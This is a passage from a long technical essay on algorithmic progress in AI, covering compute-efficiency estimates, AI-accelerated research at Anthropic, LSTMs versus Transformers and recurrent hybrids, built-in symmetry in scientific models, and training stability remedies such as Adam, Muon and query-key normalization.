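| Patel and Han | Small language models, designs and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× |
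| Amodei | His guess in early 2025 | 4× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, many benchmarks | 6× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including RL | 10× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Matching a capability that already exists | 60× |

Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can use distillation to copy a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of progress based on a few pairs of models can also be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a yearly improvement of 5¹², or 244 million-fold.

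Ho is suspicious even of his own estimate of a 10-fold gain per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the discrepancy, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

Even Amodei's lower figure is hard to reconcile with the claim he attributes to his 2017 document. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If methods also improved 4-fold a year, they contributed about half of the growth in effective compute. At that rate, a developer using five-year-old methods would need about 1,000 times as much compute to match one using current methods.

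Amodei could reply that much of the 4-fold gain comes from better data, which is on his list, or from old inventions that help more as compute grows. He could also reply that methods matter in total but no particular one does, because thousands of researchers find small improvements at a steady rate and someone else would soon have had the same idea. The second reply is probably closest to what he means, and it would explain why he can treat a 4-fold gain as routine. But it is a much weaker claim than saying new methods don't matter very much, and it fits the Transformer badly unless another team was about to invent something just as good.

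### When AI does the research

For most of this history, compute and research effort grew together, which made their effects hard to separate. AI models that do research now make it partly possible to separate them, because they can increase the amount of research without a matching increase in training compute.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute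 did not explain the speedup.

If effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, doubling its pace on a log scale would make it 144-fold. With compute still growing 4-fold, methods would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and their share of progress would rise from 44% to 72%. This assumes that the capability index METR used rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is only roughly true.

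The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate from the index is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If models from all developers are included, the estimate falls to 1.4 times, and methods would need to improve only 8-fold. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is even more tentative, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

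Even at 1.4 times, however, progress sped up for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. This counts against the view that the ingredients on the list decide nearly everything. A defender of Amodei could answer that AI systems that do research also run on compute, so more compute now leads to better methods. This would keep compute central, but it would also make developing new methods one of the main uses of compute.

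### Researchers or experiments

Developing better methods takes people to think of ideas and compute to test them. Sutskever argued in 2017 that the right algorithms follow once researchers have enough hardware, which is more plausible if compute is the scarcer of the two.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model that gives research labour and experiment compute equal weight. In the model, compute multipliers improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With the same experiment compute, a company needs 4 times the labour to double that rate and 9 times to triple it. Cotra thinks that doubling Anthropic's overall progress required between 4 and 9 times the labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, she estimates that it now takes about 10 times, close to the 12-fold speed-up that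 Anthropic's staff informally report.

The equal weighting is an assumption. If labour had an exponent of one quarter instead of one half, tripling the rate would take 81 times the labour instead of 9 times. The agreement with the staff's reports is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how far better judgement can replace experiment compute. An AI model proposed experiments on eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or training a small language model. The same coding agent always ran them, on one GPU with a limit of 40 hours, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments varied. Twenty-four human experts did the same work, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

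Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the baseline to reach the same results, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Cleverness clearly matters in these conditions, because choosing better experiments had the same effect as more than doubling the hardware. But the models' final scores have not accelerated in the same way, and have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

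The tasks also gave fast, clear feedback, which many research problems don't. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. The benchmark measures agreement with human taste, not whether the proposals would succeed, but it suggests that choosing a problem is still harder for models than choosing an experiment.

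Some ideas can't show their value in small experiments, however good the researcher. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although someone could have had the idea then. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

METR's findings suggest that labour was nevertheless a constraint at Anthropic. If experiment compute had been the only limit, adding many AI researchers would have done little except lengthen the queue for experiments. Anthropic may also have expanded its experiment compute unusually fast, which would weaken this inference. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted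 the analysis behind that conclusion.

### Experiments that would settle it

Ho and colleagues describe a test of SAT solvers, which are programs that find solutions to logical puzzles. A team ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and old solvers on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so in that field, 20 years of better algorithms helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware.

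Patel and Han's grid is the nearest equivalent for language models, but it needs to be repeated at a much larger scale. Running all 49 combinations of design and text at 10²² FLOP each would take 1,000 machines, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about six days. Tuning the older designs carefully would take several times more compute, but a large developer could afford it. If the newest design were still worth only about 4 times the compute, Amodei would be right that most work on models since GPT-2 added little. If the gain rose steadily with scale, the result would support Gundlach and colleagues' account. If the older designs failed to train at that size, the result would be the best evidence yet for Amodei's idea of blocked compute.

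A pause in the growth of training compute would be another good test. Gundlach and colleagues expect progress in methods to slow if compute stops growing, because so much of the past gain came from scale. If multipliers still rose several-fold a year, methods would have to be improving independently of scale. Ho thinks something like this may already have happened, since models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

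The leading developers could answer much of the question from their own records of which changes they adopted and how much compute each one saved, but they have good commercial reasons not to. Anthropic told METR that it had removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of those details may concern how the company uses its compute, but competitors would not gain computing capacity by reading about Anthropic's. Anthropic evidently thinks that knowing its methods would help them a good deal.

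## Whether architecture matters beyond removing obstacles

The one item about architecture on Amodei's 2023 list was symmetries, and his examples were the convolutional network and the LSTM. A symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. Both networks have a symmetry built in because they reuse the same parameters.

A convolutional network slides a small filter over an image. At each position, a 3 × 3 filter multiplies each of nine pixels by a corresponding parameter and adds up the results. The nine parameters are the same at every position, so moving a cat 20 pixels to the right moves the outputs 20 places to the right and, except at the edges, changes nothing else. Mathematicians call this property equivariance and write it as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f is the layer, x is the input and g is the change, here a shift. A layer that connects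 every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to every point of an equally large output has 100 million parameters and has to learn separately what a cat looks like in each place.

A recurrent network does the same across time. It computes its state at step t from the previous state and the new token, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), and F has the same parameters at every step. A phrase therefore has the same effect at the 10th token as at the 500th if the network is in the same state when the phrase begins.

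A Transformer also uses the same parameters at every position, so this symmetry doesn't distinguish it from an LSTM. They differ in how they access earlier text. Amodei's item requires both that a network share what it learns across positions and that information from the distant past get through, and LSTMs fail the second requirement.

### What a fixed-size state loses

An LSTM keeps what it has read in a fixed number of stored values, which it updates at each token:

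c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·z_t.

Here c is the stored value, f is the fraction of it that the network keeps, z is the new information, and i is the fraction of z that the network lets in. Old information fades unless f stays very close to 1. If f is 0.99 at every step, 37% of a value survives 100 steps, but only 0.004% survives 1,000.

Setting f to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the state has limited space. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits. Specifying one token out of a vocabulary of 50,257 takes up to 15.6 bits, so the state could hold an exact record of only about 1,000 random tokens. Real text is more predictable and takes less space, but a long document still won't fit. The network also has to select what to keep before it processes the later text, and a name that appears once on page 1 may matter on page 30.

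A Transformer avoids this decision. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. Nothing overwrites the earlier tokens. This takes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, or 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. The model also has to store all the keys and values while it runs. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that a standard attention layer needs 512 MiB of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a modern recurrent layer needs about 1 MiB at any length.

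Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same data with 1,024 tokens of context, then compared how well they predicted tokens at each position. LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but could not match them on later tokens. If the problem had been bad tuning, the LSTMs would probably have done worse on the early tokens too.

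An LSTM of fixed size plateaus because more training can't make room for the information it loses. But a bigger LSTM has a bigger state, so the limit rises as the model grows. Across a series of larger and larger LSTMs, this would look like a shallower slope, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Among Transformers, architecture seemed to matter much less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count and found little effect on loss. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. But with their exponent of 0.05, a 3% difference in loss is equivalent to using 1.8 times the compute, so a small effect on loss can still amount to a useful constant multiplier on compute.

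### Whether rankings hold as models grow

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, asked whether the best design at one size is also the best at another. They trained about 100 models of more than ten kinds, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps. They then trained the models further on language tasks.

The rankings often changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size it had a higher loss, 1.55 against 1.49, although it used more compute. The Performer approximates attention using compute that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Tripling its compute lowered its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, while a similar increase lowered the Transformer's from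 1.75 to 1.61.

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each design's results. The ordinary Transformer improved most steeply with compute, with a slope of 0.54, compared with 0.25 for the Performer and 0.08 for ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in all its layers. But a steeper slope doesn't always mean a better model. A variant with a more elaborate output layer, called a mixture of softmaxes, beat the ordinary Transformer at every size, yet its slope was only 0.43 because its lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.05 over the first four sizes.

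These results suggest that architecture can change the slope, and that most changes to the Transformer make it worse. But each line is fitted to at most five model sizes, and other researchers had developed the training recipe for Transformers, which may have favoured Transformers. The study did not test any LSTMs, and the team admits that it scaled up the largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, poorly.

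The study also contains evidence of an effect that doesn't appear on a loss curve at all. Three of its models had the same pretraining loss but very different scores on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language-understanding tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text from layer to layer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
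| MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the part that reads the input | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 |

A multiplier, a slope and a plateau all describe how much compute it takes to reach a given loss. Here the architecture changed how well a model with a given loss performed on downstream tasks. Tay and colleagues think that many SuperGLUE tasks require a model to relate two passages in the input to each other, which attention does easily and convolutions do badly. Most of the studies below judge architectures by loss alone, so they could miss differences like this.

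### Recurrent networks since 2025

Recurrent networks have returned in a much improved form. The new ones have far larger states, and their updates are simple enough for a GPU to process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which it can't do for an LSTM. Merrill and colleagues use a version called Gated DeltaNet, whose state S is a table of numbers:

S_t = α_t·S_{t−1}(I − 2β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + v_t·k_tᵀ.

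The last term writes the new value v under the key k. The bracket first weakens what the table already held under that key, or reverses its sign, and α makes older content fade. A query q then reads the table as S_t·q_t. Each layer's state holds about 550,000 numbers. Its size is still fixed, but it is much bigger and has a better way of replacing old entries.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that is recurrent and has no attention. The team trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with up to 7 billion parameters and between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. Some of the team work at NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. They therefore had an interest in the result, but the experiment was large and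 used the same training recipe for both designs.

The advantage looks like a compute multiplier that depends on the length of the text. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the best xLSTMs and the best Transformers fell close to the same line. The xLSTM seems to do better because it handles context with less compute, which leaves more for additional parameters. A formula from Kaplan and colleagues implies that attending to n tokens adds roughly n/(12d) to a Transformer's other computation, where d is the width of the network. With the 8,192 tokens Beck and colleagues usually used, that is 89% for a network of width 768 and 17% for one of width 4,096. If this is the whole explanation, the xLSTM's advantage should shrink as models grow, unless the texts get longer too.

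The study measured model quality only by loss, but recurrent networks are weakest at tasks such as copying a passage or finding one fact in a long document. Developers have therefore put more effort into hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with attention. Merrill and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect hybrids to be better than either design alone. Transformers have trouble tracking something that changes many times, such as the value of a variable as a program runs, because the changes must be processed in sequence. Recurrent layers can do this, while attention can recall earlier text exactly. They prove that hybrids can express some tasks related to running code that neither kind of layer can express alone.

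They tested this by retraining Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. These savings equal compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 2. However, the replaced layers could attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens, so the hybrid beat a Transformer that its designers had already restricted to save compute.

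The results on long texts are mixed. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both extended their context the same way. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 92.8 and Olmo 3 scored 95.8. Merrill and colleagues also report that hybrids scale more efficiently in smaller controlled experiments. The two large models alone aren't enough to tell whether the multiplier grows with scale.

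The return of recurrence partly supports Amodei's diagnosis. The original LSTM scaled poorly because of particular defects, and researchers have found more than one way to fix them. But the fixes took years of inventive work, and the hybrid still uses full attention in a quarter of its layers, which suggests that nobody has yet found a complete substitute for it.

### Built-in symmetry at scale

Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" is strongest against human knowledge that is only roughly true, because a big model eventually does better without it. But some symmetries hold exactly. For example, the forces between atoms don't depend on which way a molecule is facing, so a network loses nothing by having this symmetry built in. It might still gain nothing at large scale, if it could easily learn the symmetry from data.

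*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated solid objects that fall and collide. It compared an ordinary Transformer with a similar one that has symmetry under rotations, shifts and reflections built in. At every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the symmetric model had about half the loss of the ordinary one. The exponents for compute were 0.24 with the symmetry and 0.27 without, a difference within the margin of error, so the symmetry acted as a constant multiplier. The multiplier was large, because at these exponents halving the loss without the symmetry takes about 16 times the compute. The gain in practice may be much smaller, because the symmetric model used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same nominal compute could differ by up to tenfold in training time.

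Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a very different result in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. Their networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million training examples. The exponent for compute rose from 0.14 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry to 0.40 for eSEN, which has the most detailed geometric features. Ten times the compute cut the first network's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%, a very large change in slope. With each tenfold increase in compute, eSEN's compute multiplier over the first network would grow by a factor of about 70, which surely can't continue far beyond the range they tested.

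The formula relating loss to model size (N) and amount of data (D) shows where the studies disagree. If loss falls as A/N^α + B/D^β and the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute is γ = αβ/(α + β).

| Task and network | Model size, α | Data, β | Compute, γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects, ordinary Transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Colliding objects, symmetric Transformer | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
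| Force fields, no rotational symmetry | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Force fields, EGNN (directions as simple vectors) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Force fields, GemNet-OC (distances and angles) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Force fields, eSEN (more detailed features) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Symmetry improved the data exponent in both studies. But in the collision study it worsened the model-size exponent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the force-field study, both exponents improved.

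Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their symmetric model can represent free flight and gravity with very few parameters, while detecting collisions precisely takes a lot of ordinary computation. If so, the symmetry helps with the part of the problem that was already easy. In the force-field task, the force on an atom always depends on how its neighbours are arranged, so geometric features could help with nearly all of the task.

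The choice of networks probably matters as well. Ordinary Transformers were unstable on the force fields, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simpler network without the symmetry as their baseline. It got worse when they made it deeper, and a stronger baseline might have had a steeper slope. Their four networks also differ in more than symmetry. For example, GemNet-OC combines information about four atoms at a time. More detailed features also improved eSEN's exponent, although the less detailed version already handled rotations correctly. Much of the gain may therefore come from better geometric features, and symmetry itself may contribute less than the paper's title implies.

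AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, seems to be a counterexample. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that built-in symmetry brought no benefit and used data augmentation instead, training the network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each example so that it learned the symmetry from data. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in symmetry, but it wasn't a scaling study, so it gives no evidence about slopes.

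It does fit one of the collision results. When Brehmer and colleagues limited the data, the symmetric Transformer did much better than the ordinary one, but training the ordinary one with augmentation for thousands of passes over the data closed the gap. When data was plentiful and the models saw it only once, augmentation made no difference and the symmetric model kept its lead. Augmentation should therefore help most when examples are scarce and training repeats them many times.

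Data supply can't explain the force-field result, however. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their molecules for 100 passes, augmentation stopped the ordinary network from overfitting and restored its exponent of 0.14, so the augmented copies were about as good as new molecules. eSEN's lead still grew with compute. Penalising the ordinary network for breaking the symmetry didn't improve its slope for compute, and made training take six times as much compute. On this task, at least at the scale of a university laboratory, neither more data nor a better objective substituted for the right architecture.

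Language has no exact symmetry as useful as rotation, apart from the symmetry across positions that LSTMs and Transformers already share. These studies are therefore stronger evidence about scientific models than about chatbots, but they refute the general claim that architecture can only shift a scaling curve, not change its slope.

### Two of Amodei's predictions

The evidence supports Amodei's remark to Patel that an LSTM would have a different slope. He allowed that it might still reach human-level intelligence, but that depends on how long one is willing to wait. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute to match a notable Transformer of 2023. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the LSTM would be about four years behind, and the gap widens as models improve. On tasks that depend on exact recall from a long text, an LSTM might never catch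 up at any realistic size.

His other prediction was that a second invention as important as the Transformer, perhaps for handling very long time dependencies, would speed up progress only slightly. This is reasonable if the invention multiplies compute efficiency by a constant, because that would bring progress forward once without changing its later pace. At the same growth rate, the hybrid's 35% saving equals about four months of growth in compute, and a 16-fold gain equals about two years.

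A steeper slope would speed up progress every year. In the force fields, each year's growth in compute would lower the ordinary network's loss by 18% and eSEN's by 43%. Amodei's two remarks are therefore hard to reconcile. If the Transformer steepened the slope, an equally important invention might well do so again, and its benefit would keep growing. He could answer that Transformers already give every token access to all the earlier ones, so no comparable obstacle is left to remove. That is plausible for memory, but people fully recognized the LSTM's obstacle only after someone had removed it, so Transformers could also have one that people have not yet recognized. The small gains of recent hybrids support his view better, since years of work on alternatives to attention have not produced another jump as large as the Transformer's in language models.

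### Comparisons at larger scale

The best test for language would be to train LSTMs, xLSTMs, hybrids and Transformers on the same text, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and separate tuning for each design. A 10²² FLOP Transformer run would take about 28 hours on 100 machines that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The LSTM would take much longer because it has to process its text sequentially. If the designs' compute multipliers stayed constant as budgets grew, a better architecture would give a one-off reduction in compute. Amodei would need to add architecture to his 2026 list if the multipliers kept growing.

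Comparisons of architectures should measure more than loss. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares a full Transformer with six hybrids, fitting separate scaling laws for average loss and for prediction that relies on distant text. This is the right design, but the main analysis stops at 217 million parameters. A larger version should also compare models with equal loss on practical tasks, because such models differed so much on those tasks in 2022.

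To test built-in symmetry, researchers could train the collision study's matched pair of Transformers on force fields, if they can make them stable, and the four force-field networks on collisions. If the slopes depended on the task, the domain would determine whether built-in symmetry helps at scale. If they depended on the networks, the reported slopes would mostly reflect particular designs, and a better ordinary network might remove the difference.

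## Conditioning and numerical stability

A network can have a suitable architecture, good data and plenty of compute and still learn very little if each training step moves some parameters much too far and others hardly at all. Both of Amodei's lists end with this problem. In 2023 he told Patel that models will learn as long as you don't do "something stupid like condition them badly numerically". In 2026 he said that numerical stability lets the compute flow "in this laminar way", meaning smoothly. Conditioning and stability fit at the end of the list because they add nothing by themselves but determine how much of the compute and data the model can use.

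### Steep and shallow directions

Suppose a model has only two parameters, x and y, and its loss is

L = ½(x² + 100y²).

The minimum is at x = y = 0, and the loss curves 100 times more sharply along y than along x. With step size η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η. If η is above 0.02, y overshoots zero and ends up further from it than before. At η = 0.021, the error in y grows by 10% a step, or about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The developer therefore has to keep η below 0.02, where x shrinks by less than 2% a step.

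The best fixed step size is 2/101. Both errors then shrink by about 2% per step (a factor of 99/101), so cutting them a thousandfold takes about 345 steps. Replacing y with u = 10y turns the loss into ½(x² + u²), which is equally steep in every direction, so a single step of size 1 lands exactly on the minimum.

Every step uses the same amount of compute, so bad conditioning wastes more than 99% of the compute in this example. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the ratio between the steepest and shallowest directions. With a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100, the same improvement takes about 34,500 steps. A real network has billions of parameters, and the steep directions change during training, so nobody can choose the right units once and for all. The usual remedies approximate the right units.

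### What each remedy fixes

Careful initialization keeps signals at a reasonable size when training starts. A layer that adds up d random terms produces a total about √d times as large as one term, so developers divide the random starting parameters by √d. Small errors in this scaling compound with depth. Over 60 layers, a signal multiplied by 1.1 at each layer grows to about 304 times its original size, and one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to about 0.2% of it. The gradient travels back through the same layers and can explode or vanish in the same way.

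Residual connections give the signal a direct route through the network. Each block outputs x + f(x) instead of f(x), so its input survives even if f contributes nothing useful. But the signal grows as the blocks add to it. A 48-layer Transformer makes 96 additions, and if they are independent and equally large, their sum is about 9.8 times the size of one. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) explains that GPT-2's developers multiplied the relevant starting parameters by 1/√(2N), where N is the number of layers, to cancel this growth at the start of training.

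Normalization layers control the size of the signals throughout training. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list. It turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into about (0.85, 1.13). If a layer starts to produce outputs 100 times too large, RMSNorm brings them back to the normal scale before they reach the next layer.

Adam, Amodei's own example of good conditioning, adjusts the step for each parameter. The version most developers use, AdamW, changes a parameter w to

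w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

Here m and v are running averages of the parameter's gradient and squared gradient, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay. In the two-parameter example, the gradient along y is 100 times as large as the gradient along x at the same distance from the minimum. Plain SGD multiplies both gradients by the same learning rate, so its steps differ by the same factor. Dividing by √v removes most of that difference, so the steps along x and y are similar in size.

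Adam's rescaling doesn't help, however, when the steep direction runs diagonally. If the loss is steep when x and y change together and shallow when they change in opposite directions, both parameters have the same curvature on their own, so rescaling them separately leaves the ratio at 100.

The best step size depends on the size of the model, and trying ten step sizes on the largest model is too expensive, so developers use scaling rules to predict it from smaller ones. muP makes the step size for most layers inversely proportional to the network's width, so a developer can tune a network of width 256 and use a sixteenth of its step size for those layers at width 4,096. Some teams instead fit a simpler rule to small experiments. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, found that the best step size fell roughly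 as one over the square root of the parameter count. The largest model in the family uses 27 times as many parameters per token as the smallest and was trained with a peak step size 5.7 times smaller.

### Failures in large runs

These remedies have not made large training runs entirely stable. In 2022 the loss of Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spiked on about 20 occasions during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team each time returned to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. Meta had similar trouble with its language model OPT and lowered the step size before restarting.

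Most spikes are harmless. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark scores almost to chance. Ling's developers skipped the affected update and mixed the same data back in later. This worked, suggesting that the problem was the timing of the data rather than their content.

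One likely cause of spikes is that v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, adjusts too slowly when gradients grow. Suppose a parameter's gradient suddenly becomes ten times as large and stays there. If v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, then ten steps later the parameter is moving about 4.9 times as far per step as normal. If v averages over roughly the last 20 steps, it is moving only about 1.1 times as far. Several teams have stopped spikes by shortening this average. But K2-Horizon's developers used the short average from the start and still had many spikes, so this can't be the only cause.

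A second explanation starts from the shape of the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The minimum is a long curved valley with walls much steeper in some places than in others. Gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η, the same limit that gave 0.02 above. If training starts where the valley is too steep, the parameters bounce between its walls and the loss rises. In one run with η = 0.95, the loss rose tenfold within two steps before the parameters settled in a flatter part of the valley. It is still unknown whether loss spikes in large models happen this way.

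K2-Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, is a recent example of an unstable training run. The team trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens with AdamW and had to rewind it past the latest saved copy 40 times. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Restarting from step 199,500 repeatedly produced another spike in almost the same place, until the engineers went back to step 196,000. A little later the run got stuck again, and the system restarted it more than 40 times from one saved copy before rewinding slightly further solved the problem. The size of the gradient gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and those steps may already be part of the spike.

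Neither model size nor data alone explains the instability. The team rewound its 7-billion-parameter model 43 times and its 32-billion-parameter model only 13 times, although both saw the same data in the same order. The 7-billion-parameter model used twice the step size, which may have contributed. Training was very stable in a smaller project, *OPEN-1B* (2026), where only two batches triggered the procedure for skipping steps.

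All this took time and compute, but not much. The longest rewind in training the 375-billion-parameter model discarded less than 1% of the run, and the finished model is competitive with other strong open models.

### Reproducing large failures in small models

Spikes that appear only in enormous runs are very hard to study. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of failure, in which the loss gets worse gradually and does not recover. They produced two such failures in small models by using large step sizes.

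Attention can make a Transformer's training unstable. It turns query-key scores into weights by taking exponentials, so a score 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. When scores grow into the thousands, almost all the weight goes to a single token and learning breaks down. Normalizing the queries and keys before comparing them prevents this. With that change, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at an extremely high step size of 0.3.

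The second problem concerns the scores from which the model calculates its token probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from drifting together. In small models without weight decay, they drifted until training failed. A small penalty on the drift, which PaLM's developers had introduced, fixed this. Weight decay also fixed it in the larger models.

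In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every model whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 failed. They plotted this score against model size and predicted from the curve that a model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained at a step size of 0.01 without query and key normalization, would also exceed 10,000. They then trained that model, and it failed with a maximum score close to what they had predicted.

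They also tested muP. It kept the best step size constant as models grew, as intended, but it did not lower the loss or make models more tolerant of a badly chosen step size. It also did not remove the need to normalize the queries and keys. Even with that normalization, larger models were more sensitive to the step size, so a setup that works at one scale may fail at a larger one. Adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than adding width.

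### Muon, Kimi K2 and newer designs

Muon, a recent optimizer, corrects for the diagonal directions that Adam misses. It treats a layer's parameters as a table and uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to give the whole update about the same strength in every direction. The Chinese company Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2 (unrelated to K2-Horizon), a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

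*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its model, says attention scores exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a medium-sized test run, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Moonshot could not normalize the queries and keys, because its memory-saving form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use. Instead, it checked the largest score in each attention head after every training step. If that score, S, was above 100, Moonshot shrank the parameters that produce the queries and keys, multiplying each set by √(100/S) in the simplest case. For a score of 400, this halves both sets and brings the score back to 100. The scores hit this cap early in training, then fell below it on their own after about 30% of the run. Training ran through 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

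K2-Horizon's largest model trained on almost as much text and needed 40 rewinds. But the two runs differ in architecture, data and step-size schedule as well as in optimizer, so the optimizer alone may not explain the contrast. Moonshot's fix also doesn't work in every setting. *Musec* (2026) reports that in small models at high step sizes, both Muon and Moonshot's version of it got worse while a newer method stayed stable. On the smallest model, all the methods did about equally well at lower step sizes, so the newer method mainly widened the range of settings that work there.

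The Chinese developer DeepSeek dealt with a similar side effect in its manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Hyper-connections replace the single residual route with several parallel ones and let the network learn how to mix them at each layer. This makes the network more flexible, but the signal no longer passes through unchanged, and small amplifications can compound as in the 60-layer example. DeepSeek's version restricts each mixing table to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all add up to 1. Such a table can only take weighted averages, so no number of them in a row can amplify the signal. The restriction applies only to the mixing, so what the layers add to the signal can still grow.

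In both cases a more ambitious method created a numerical problem, and a second method fixed it.

### How much better optimizers help

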